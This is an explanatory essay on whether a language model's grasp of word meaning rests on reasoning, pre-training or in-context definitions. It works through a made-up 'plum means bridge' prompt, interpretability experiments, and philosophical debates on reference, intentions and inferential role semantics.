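# Whether a language model's grasp of meaning depends on reasoning or on pre-training and in-context demonstrations

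## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which can explain a word, translate it, and use it sensibly in a sentence that nobody has written before. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this amounts to grasping meaning, i.e. understanding an expression and not merely producing it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 researchers who work on computer processing of human language. In it, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

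Explanations of the ability usually point to one of three things: the model reasons, or it absorbed an enormous body of text in training, or the user put the needed information into the prompt (the text that the model receives). Which of them the ability depends on is harder to settle than it looks, partly because of the word "depends". A small example helps:

"In this text 'plum' means bridge. Lorries over ten tonnes may not cross the plum. May a twelve-tonne lorry use it?"

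The right answer is no.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a string of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers, so by the upper layers the numbers for "it" can carry information about the plum and about bridges. The weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine what each layer does. At the top, the network assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, given all the earlier tokens, which Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A single run from input text to probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce a longer answer, the software picks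 a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text that can run to trillions of words, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Some developers end this stage with "mid-training" on a smaller, better selection of text, often mathematics or code (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses and on responses ranked by preference. Many now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for a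 correct final answer.

A model can also adapt to a task from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The material may be a definition, as with "plum", or a demonstration, which is a worked example such as "A nine-tonne lorry: yes. A fifteen-tonne lorry: no." Finally, a model can write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. Users once had to ask for these steps, typically with the words "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write them without being asked.

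### What goes into the "no"

The prompt doesn't explain "tonne", "lorry" or "cross". Whatever the model knows about these words is parametric knowledge, stored in its weights during training, mostly in pre-training. Ordinary text does not use "plum" for a bridge, so that meaning has to come from the prompt, as contextual knowledge. Neither source contains the answer, so the model has to infer it. Twelve is more than ten, so the ban covers this lorry, and since using a bridge means crossing it, the lorry may not use it. That last step depends on the definition, because using an edible plum has nothing to do with crossing it.

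In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) study a very similar question. They prompt a model with new English meanings for familiar Mandarin nouns, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and have it translate sentences containing those nouns. They make the same distinction between parametric and contextual knowledge.

The sources are not independent, so their contributions cannot be added up. The definition of "plum" helps only a model that already has something stored about bridges. Without pre-training, the definition would just link one unfamiliar token to another.

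### Three meanings of "depends on"

The claim that a model's grasp of "bridge" depends on reasoning could be about what understanding consists in. On this reading, grasping the word partly means being able to infer from "the lorry is on the bridge" that there is something underneath the lorry. A system that couldn't do this wouldn't understand the word, however fluently it produced it. (Theories of meaning disagree about this, and some look to reference or to a speaker's intentions instead.) The claim could also be about acquisition, meaning that the model came to grasp the word by reasoning. Or it could be about use, meaning what has to be in place, or has to happen, when the model answers.

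People can agree on every fact about two programs and still disagree about which has the deeper understanding, because they mean different things by "understanding". *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object falls. LOOK-UP searches a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in test performance will credit LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding, while someone who thinks it consists in internal structure, and that test scores are only indirect evidence of it, will choose EQUATION.

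Neither verdict depends on where the table or the formula came from. But Chen and colleagues discuss accounts on which a system understands "strawberry" only if its ability traces back, perhaps through the people who wrote its training text, to actual strawberries. On these accounts, how a system acquired an ability is part of what understanding is, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

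Once these questions are separated, reasoning and pre-training no longer look like strict alternatives. Pre-training is part of a model's history, while reasoning is something the model may do as it answers, or something its understanding may partly consist of. An answer can depend on both, just as a person who gets a result by long division probably learned the method at school.

Decent evidence supports the comparison. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how strongly each of 5 million pre-training documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger), but the answers to the mathematical questions almost never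 did. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a procedure, such as how to calculate a slope, and the same documents influenced answers to many questions of the same type. The mathematics was simple and the documents were only a sample of the training text, but the contrast is what one would expect if pre-training had taught the models a method.

More recently, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response, the second of which was "Okay". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. So the base model already had most of the ability before reinforcement learning. That ability should not be attributed to ordinary web pages alone, though, because the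 mid-training data included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which opened with "Okay".

Researchers still dispute how much post-training adds. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, in controlled synthetic tasks, that post-training brought real gains only where the model had learned the basic operations in pre-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar position but adds that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the base model's abilities. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest a larger role for post-training, since on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced before. This dispute is about how a model acquires its abilities, and no outcome would make pre-training an alternative to reasoning.

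The alternative to reasoning is recall, in which a model answers a question because its training text contained that question and its answer, or something close to them. Both can come from pre-training, but they differ in how the model produces its answer.

### Reasoning in text and reasoning inside the network

On one influential and demanding account of reasoning, which Millière and Buckner discuss, a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it, and it is doubtful that language models do this. On less demanding accounts, whether something counts as reasoning depends on the kind of process involved. A learned habit of printing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" works only for that content, whereas a rule for comparing weights works equally well for lorries and elephants. In this report, reasoning means moving from some contents to others that they support, which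 experiments can partly test.

Reasoning need not leave a written trace. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as a two-stage process. Given an input x, the model π first generates intermediate steps, z ~ π(· | x), and then an answer that depends on the input and those steps, a ~ π(· | x, z). The reasoning is explicit if the steps are written out as text and implicit if they are internal states of the network. Given the plum prompt, one model might write "Twelve is more than ten, so the ban applies" before it answers. Another might print "No" at once and could still have made the comparison in its layers.

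Networks do carry out such comparisons. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small, an early model with only pre-training, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Across 10,000 such prompts, the model gave endings later than the starting year more probability than the rest, by an average of about 82 percentage points. They traced this effect to a small part of the network, where some components pick out the starting year and pass it on, and later ones raise the probability of larger numbers. When they fed that part misleading input, the model could no longer do the task. They concluded that the mechanism goes beyond memorization but falls short of full mathematical competence.

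A forward pass can also chain two steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the output became "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so recall and reasoning can both contribute to a single word. The paper's examples are selected successes, and its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

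Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that current types of model cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one forward pass, but can solve more of them by writing more tokens. In practice, models have been getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, without written reasoning, correctly answered 46% of two-step and 18% of three-step factual questions, and 60% and 34% when the prompt also included a meaningless count from 1 to 300.

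A model may have reasoned even if it wrote no chain of thought. A written chain of thought is also weak evidence of reasoning, since Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of its steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

### Why correct answers are not enough

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. For Millière and Rathkopf, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student may pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because they panic.

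A program could answer the plum question correctly without using the definition or doing any arithmetic, by printing "No" whenever the prompt contains "may not". Real models have used similar shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict which option was correct. When they removed that clue, BERT did no better than chance.

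A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the case of a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions show the relevant ability. Chan and colleagues doubt that a base model's output is an attempt at a correct answer at all. Textbooks print wrong answers in order to explain the mistake, so a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation. In their view, even a valid conclusion from such a model is a by-product of producing plausible text. This seems right as a warning about how to read test scores, but it would need more support as a claim about what goes on inside the model, because a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Millière and Buckner call confusing the two the "redescription fallacy".

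A counterfactual test deals with part of the problem by changing the prompt so that the possible sources of an answer lead to different answers. The original plum question does this badly, because the program that ignores the definition also gets it right. "Could a hungry driver eat the plum?" is better, because the stored meaning leads to yes and the definition to no. To check for the inference, one can raise the limit from ten tonnes to fifteen. The lorry is now allowed to cross, so a program that only matches "may not" with "No" gets the answer wrong.

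Such a test needs a baseline. If a model denies that plums are edible even without the redefinition, its denial with the redefinition is no evidence that it adopted the new meaning. Wu and colleagues also ran their sentences without any redefinition. Models gave the familiar translation 86% of the time when the sentence suited the word and 71% when it did not, so an odd sentence alone can lead a model away from the usual meaning.

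The two versions must also pose the same task. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier benchmark that compared questions about real facts with a separate set of questions about invented ones, because any gap in scores might only have meant that one set was harder. *MemoReason* instead keeps each document and question but replaces the names, numbers and dates, under rules that preserve, for example, the order of events.

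Even a well-made test of this kind mainly shows which meaning a model uses when a supplied definition conflicts with the stored one. If a model follows a conflicting definition of "plum", we still don't know how much it relies on definitions that match its stored meanings, which are more common. If it keeps treating the plum as a fruit, it may have failed to take in the definition, or it may have taken it in but still answered from the stronger association, and its answer would be the same either way.

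## Can words have meaning if whoever produces them has no thoughts?

Anyone who marks a model's "no" as correct assumes that the word means no. Some philosophers dispute that assumption. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example from Hilary Putnam. Ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke's claim is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

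The obvious explanation is that Luke had a thought to express and the ants did not. If that is the whole explanation, text from a model without thoughts, however elaborate, has no more meaning than the ants' trails.

### Which comes first, thought or language?

Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957) gave the best-known version of the view that the meaning of words depends on the thoughts of whoever produces them. Leighton explains in *Do LLMs Speak?* that, for Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to form a belief or respond in some other way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic may empty a theatre, but has not meant anything by it. John Searle similarly held that beliefs and intentions are about things in their own right, while sounds and marks are about things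 only because speakers use them to represent something.

Grice's conditions are demanding. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates perfectly well, and probably has no intentions about how her parents will recognise her intentions. So a defender of this view needs a simpler kind of intention.

Donald Davidson, in "Thought and Talk" (1975), denied that either thought or language comes first. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time, because each is evidence about the other. Davidson also argued that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts. He held that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding arises only in interpreting other people. Many readers find this hard to accept, since it seems to deny beliefs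 to dogs and babies. On Davidson's view, nobody could establish that a model has thoughts before settling whether it speaks.

Saul Kripke, Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that much of what individuals mean depends on the language they share with others. Kripke observed that a person who has picked up the name "Feynman" can use it to refer to Feynman without being able to tell him from another physicist, because a chain of speakers connects that use of the name to Feynman. Putnam observed that people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms with "elm", since they rely on experts to say which trees are elms. In Burge's example, a patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so his belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because the community's use of the word helps determine even what he believes. Philosophers call these views externalism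 because, according to them, facts outside the speaker's head help determine what words refer to.

### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. They reason that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models do not have such intentions.

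Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she still said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though all her listeners understood her differently. Context-sensitive words work similarly. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

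So far, intentions only choose among meanings that the words already have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the premise to all words by arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and that infinitely many possible languages could give them one, so something about the speaker must settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and which English she is using depends on the speaker. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

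The extension seems weaker than the examples. In Sita's case, an intention overrides the context, but this doesn't show whether context can settle a word's meaning when nobody has an intention. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. One could equally say that the question and the rest of the sentence settle its meaning.

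To support the second premise, they point to how models work. Tokens need not be meaningful units, and the string "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can process images or proteins, so nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Software also picks each token partly at random, so a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita, by contrast, is expressing one belief however she words her answer.

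The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers adjust a token's numbers to its context, so a model can represent the two kinds of bat differently. The point about training comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since a trained model may do more than its training objective describes. Looking for intentions in a description of the machinery is also a more general problem because, as the blogger anotherpanacea notes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, an account of neurons firing would leave out people's intentions too.

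Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation of something and the words produced. The Dallas experiment found something of roughly this form, since replacing the model's internal activity for Texas changed its answer. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that this activity represents only how the word "Texas" behaves in text, not the state of Texas, and the experiment cannot rule this out. The second premise therefore remains open, and a description of tokens and training objectives won't establish it.

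Another objection is that a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, not in a link to things in the world. The easiest case is "and". On this theory, to mean "and" by a word is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and to infer either of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that a model's text follows these rules. But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without expressing the concept "and". The pattern amounts to that concept only if A and B can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's sentences cannot be. Their reply therefore depends on their main argument and adds no independent support to it.

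Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers supply the meaning. If Sita came across an ant trail in the shape of her sentence about the bat, she would think of one kind of bat and read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. They call meaning that rests on this sort of pretence "ersatz meaning". The pretence is often useful, because the reading that makes a chatbot's answer relevant and true is usually the one from which the reader learns something. They accept that this leaves a puzzle about how people gain knowledge from text in which nobody has asserted anything.

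### Does borrowing a word require an intention?

The pretence works far better with a chatbot than with ants, presumably because people wrote most of the training text and meant what they wrote. Several philosophers think this connection to human writers gives the chatbot's outputs a meaning of their own.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on how little Luke knows. He has read one false sentence about Peano, and what he believes about "Peano" is actually true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on that sentence has received a string with the same history, so its lack of experience with Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him. Whether it does refer to him depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name this way, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They compare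 the model to Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and has learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They think most people would count Izzy as a member of the community. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so his case suggests that isolation doesn't prevent reference and leaves open whether a lack of thoughts would.

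Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing also requires an intention. They quote Kripke, who wrote that a person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weak version of this requirement plausible, as long as it is no stricter for models than for small children, who don't reflect on their linguistic community either. They do not claim that models meet the requirement.

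According to Koch in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the purpose of the intention is to make sure that a person's later uses of a name continue the earlier uses of others. People form this intention when they learn the name. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and it keeps referring to the same thing unless they decide to use it differently. Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose, because pre-training adjusts the network to use names as the training text uses them. A model trained this way will not start using "Napoleon" for something else, as the aardvark's owner did. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so if the argument works, words can refer even when whatever produced them has no thoughts.

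But pre-training directly preserves only patterns of words, and critics doubt that this is enough to continue a chain of speakers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model produces are connected to human chains of speakers, and suggests that they get their meaning from the intentions behind the model's design. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

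The plum prompt from the first section raises a further difficulty. Pre-training alone would lead the model to use "plum" for the fruit, so if the word stands for a bridge in its answer, the model has borrowed that use from the user. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user this way, with a reference limited to that conversation. But the continuity between the user's use and the model's then comes from the model's ability to follow the prompt, even against the habits it learned in pre-training.

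In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp questions whether each user of a word has to contribute an intention. In what Pepp calls subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the producer's beliefs and intentions. On the consumerist view, words carry their meaning in the language, whatever the user believes or intends, so a speaker or a model could borrow a name without intending to. Pepp thinks human language has meaning in both ways, but a model's output has it only in the consumerist way.

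Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to conceding such a case. Suppose Sita overhears the remark about the bat, doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. They accept that the first speaker's intention, not Sita's, determines what she has reported. They add that people rarely use ambiguous words this way. Models could do so routinely, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye would insist that Sita, unlike a model, is at least deferring to someone.

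Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer an account of meaning that does not even require whoever produces the words to belong to a community. They call meaning basic when it comes directly from an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, and derivative when it comes from a causal connection to such a source. For example, if a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make it.

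Models also write new sentences, which a photocopier doesn't. Copying the words one by one is not enough to make a sentence meaningful. A program that drew single words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by a fluke, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. A program that replaces the name in a sentence with another might turn this one into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the process reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models similarly preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by the conventions of its language. Models produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

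Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. This seems to prove less than they want, because both the English* texts and the model's outputs are intelligible to speakers of English*, so the model still passes the test. Externalists also expect that two systems can be identical inside and mean different things. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have had the same beliefs about "water" as people here, and their word would still have referred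 to a different liquid.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more convincingly that intelligibility by itself gives only ersatz meaning. Lederman and Mahowald agree that marks made by the wind can be intelligible without being meaningful. Their account therefore depends on the causal link to human text, and on whether that link is preserved when a model produces new sentences, as it is when a text is photocopied.

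### A name for something new

The causal link is missing when a model makes up a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state facts about them without revealing who they were. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Assuming nobody had called him that before, the name cannot have inherited this reference from the training text.

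In a second version of the task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names, so even the things it names did not exist until it drew them.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some human intention could still supply the reference, and find a problem with each candidate:

- The people who gave feedback in post-training might supply it, but models without such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful.
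- The model's creators might, much as the maker of a thermometer gives meaning to a reading of a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But then two identical models, one built as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, would differ in whether their words meant anything.
- The user who asked for the name might, but a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
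- The reader might, and they consider this the most promising option. However, if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from them, and the frogs would still not be speaking English.

The case of the random prompt doesn't settle whether derived meaning needs a human source. Someone who believes it does can say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody when the prompt is random, and that in the ordinary case the name gets its reference from the user's request.

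Koch also suggests that a model could introduce a name, such as "Marion Starlight", by giving a description. The description's words would have borrowed meanings and together pick out Robespierre. One test is to imagine that the model gets some facts wrong, so that its description fits his ally Saint-Just better. If the name then refers to Saint-Just, the description fixes the reference. If it still refers to Robespierre, something else must connect the name to him, and the model's own intention is an obvious candidate.

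Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest solution would be for language models to have intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Attributing a "desire" to fall to an apple predicts nothing we could specify in advance. But if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and we assume the model believes it, we can easily predict that the model will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Calculating the same result from the weights would be hopeless. On this view, a model could intend "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and the usual theory of how people introduce names would apply to it.

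They claim only that the case is some evidence for such intentions. It will do little to persuade those who think that beliefs require consciousness or a particular inner structure. It also does not weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. If new names do require an intention, that premise is right about them, and the second premise, that models have no such intentions, must be rejected.

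### Meaning something and understanding it

A photocopy of a Chinese poem is meaningful even though the photocopier understands no Chinese. In the same way, a model's words could mean something without the model understanding them. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Koch draws the same distinction. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald say that their account does not require models to have semantic understanding, and that they are open to the idea that models lack it. One could consistently accept every argument from borrowing and still hold that no model has understood any words.

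Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise does bear on understanding. On most accounts, a system that has no beliefs, even implicit ones, about what words mean does not understand them, even if its outputs have meaning. Refuting their first premise would therefore leave open the doubt about whether models understand words. Interpretationism supports the view that they do, at least to some degree, since a model that intends a name to stand for Robespierre, and has beliefs about him, has at least some grasp of the name. That grasp may be slight, as Lederman and Mahowald note that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs too. Davidson would require considerably more for belief, including the ability to interpret others and the idea that a belief can be false.

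People can pick up a word from others without understanding it well. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, but would normally infer from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some ability to draw such inferences, but they see no reason why a model should lack it, since connections between words are what it learns.

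## Is understanding a word the ability to reason with it?

Inferential role semantics extends to words in general the idea that "and" gets its meaning from the inferences it allows. On this theory, understanding "elm" largely consists in being able to make inferences such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". If the theory is right, reasoning is part of understanding a word, and a model might understand "elm" without the communicative intentions that Grice required.

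### The parrot that says "red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed this approach, and Robert Brandom later built a full theory of language on it. One of Brandom's examples is a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Its reports may be as reliable as a person's, but the parrot doesn't understand them because it can't reason with them. A person who calls a tomato red can conclude that it is coloured and that it isn't green. She can give a reason for her claim, such as having seen the tomato in daylight, and she may take the claim back if she learns that the light was red. For Sellars and Brandom, grasping the concept "red" is knowing how to make inferences like these.

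Most of these inferences depend on the meanings of words rather than on formal logic. "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia" supports "Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" because of what "west" and "east" mean. Someone who accepts the first sentence but denies the second shows that she has not understood them. Answering the plum question requires a similar step, from using a bridge to crossing it.

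Brandom treats all this as a social practice. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to what follows from it, and others may ask what entitles her to say it. If she announces a ten-tonne limit, for example, she has committed herself to turning away a twelve-tonne lorry, whether or not she has thought about it. Whiting explains in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that, on this view, understanding a language is the practical ability to keep track of these commitments and entitlements.

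Philosophers disagree about whether a model can take part in this practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only produce candidate moves, and people decide whether those moves count. By contrast, Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits models because it does not start from mental states, so its supporters can stay neutral about whether models have any. They also see a source of norms in post-training, where people rank a model's responses and so hold it to their standards. In Brandom's theory, however, speakers also hold one another to standards and answer for what they say. A model can point out a contradiction in a user's argument, but it is less clear whether it can be responsible for its own claims.

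A more familiar complaint is that models can't explain their answers because they can't access the processes that produced them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that "Why did you say that?" is usually a request for a justification, not a description of the mechanism, and that people have no clear view of their own mechanisms either. This seems right, and it fits Brandom's theory, in which the reasons that matter are those a speaker can offer to defend a claim.

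### Learning a word's role from text

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version of the theory that places a word's role inside the individual thinker, where a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings because it never encounters the things that words stand for.

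Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house for posting very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things a word refers to can't determine the concept. People recognise the odd stamps because they know a stamp's role, which is roughly that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already connected to "payment". Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

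Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains these roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a system that predicts the writing well may recover some of the concepts, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of it over time. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more concrete case. It has never been shown a zinc ion, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs.

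These comparisons show only that such learning is possible. For language, they cite a text-trained model that recovered much of the geometry of colour, i.e. which colours are close to which. They call the evidence a "promising, partial affirmative". If they are right, a model learns to understand words in pre-training, and that understanding is partly an ability to reason.

### Which inferences fix the meaning?

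Nobody draws every inference that a word allows. A child knows that a bridge goes over something, and an engineer can also infer how it will behave in a high wind. The child presumably understands "bridge" too, so some inferences seem to belong to the word's meaning and others seem to depend on further facts about bridges.

W. V. O. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that there is no principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this against inferential role theories in their book *Holism* (1992). They argued that without such a line, either all of a word's inferences fix its meaning or none do. The view that all of them do is called meaning holism. It implies that any new belief about bridges changes what a person means by "bridge", and that probably no two people mean the same thing by the word. Fodor and Lepore thought it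 better to conclude that none of a word's inferences fix its meaning.

Sellars kept a version of the distinction between truths that hold in virtue of meaning and other truths. According to Matsui, he explained truth in virtue of meaning through rules of inference, which a community can revise as its inquiries develop. Brandom accepts holism, but holds that people can communicate by keeping track of each other's commitments even if their words don't have identical inferential roles. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a word's role grows gradually. The word "water" already had plenty of meaning before chemists discovered water's composition, and the discovery added connections to "hydrogen" and "oxygen".

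This last answer seems the most useful for language models. A child, an engineer and a model could share much of the role of the word "bridge" without sharing all of it. But on this view, understanding doesn't begin at any particular number of correct inferences, and a test can only sample those inferences. Somebody also has to decide which inferences count most, which is close to the problem Quine raised.

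Fodor and Lepore also raised an objection about phrases. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But if a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" doesn't follow from the role of either word. Forrai (2009), in *Brandom and Two Problems of Conceptual Role Semantics*, considers this objection answered and notes that the answer uses Brandom's version of the theory.

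Another worry is that inferences only connect words to other words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes the fear that a language game without any grounding in experience would fail to "latch onto the world". Brandom avoids this by including in a word's role what a speaker observes before using it and what she does afterwards. By that standard, a model trained only on text lacks part of the role of "red". Unlike a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things, it can connect "red" to "coloured", but it has never seen anything red. The gap matters less for "and" or "prime number", and models that also process images may partly fill it.

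### Is a statistical link an inference?

Piantadosi and Hill say that once a model assigns a high probability to stamps being "affixed" to "letters", it has acquired part of the role of those words. But a continuation can be probable without being supported by the preceding text. "Once upon a" makes "time" almost certain without giving any reason for it, and a model trained on flat-earth forums might assign a high probability to "flat" after "The Earth is". Millière and Buckner consider it unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to inferential roles or only simulate them, because inferences, unlike correlations, can be correct or incorrect.

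A model's word probabilities alone can't settle whether it understands a word. It might complete "It rained all night, so the ground is" with "wet" because it has stored the phrase, or because it has learned something general about what rain does. Two well-known thought experiments concern whether that difference matters.

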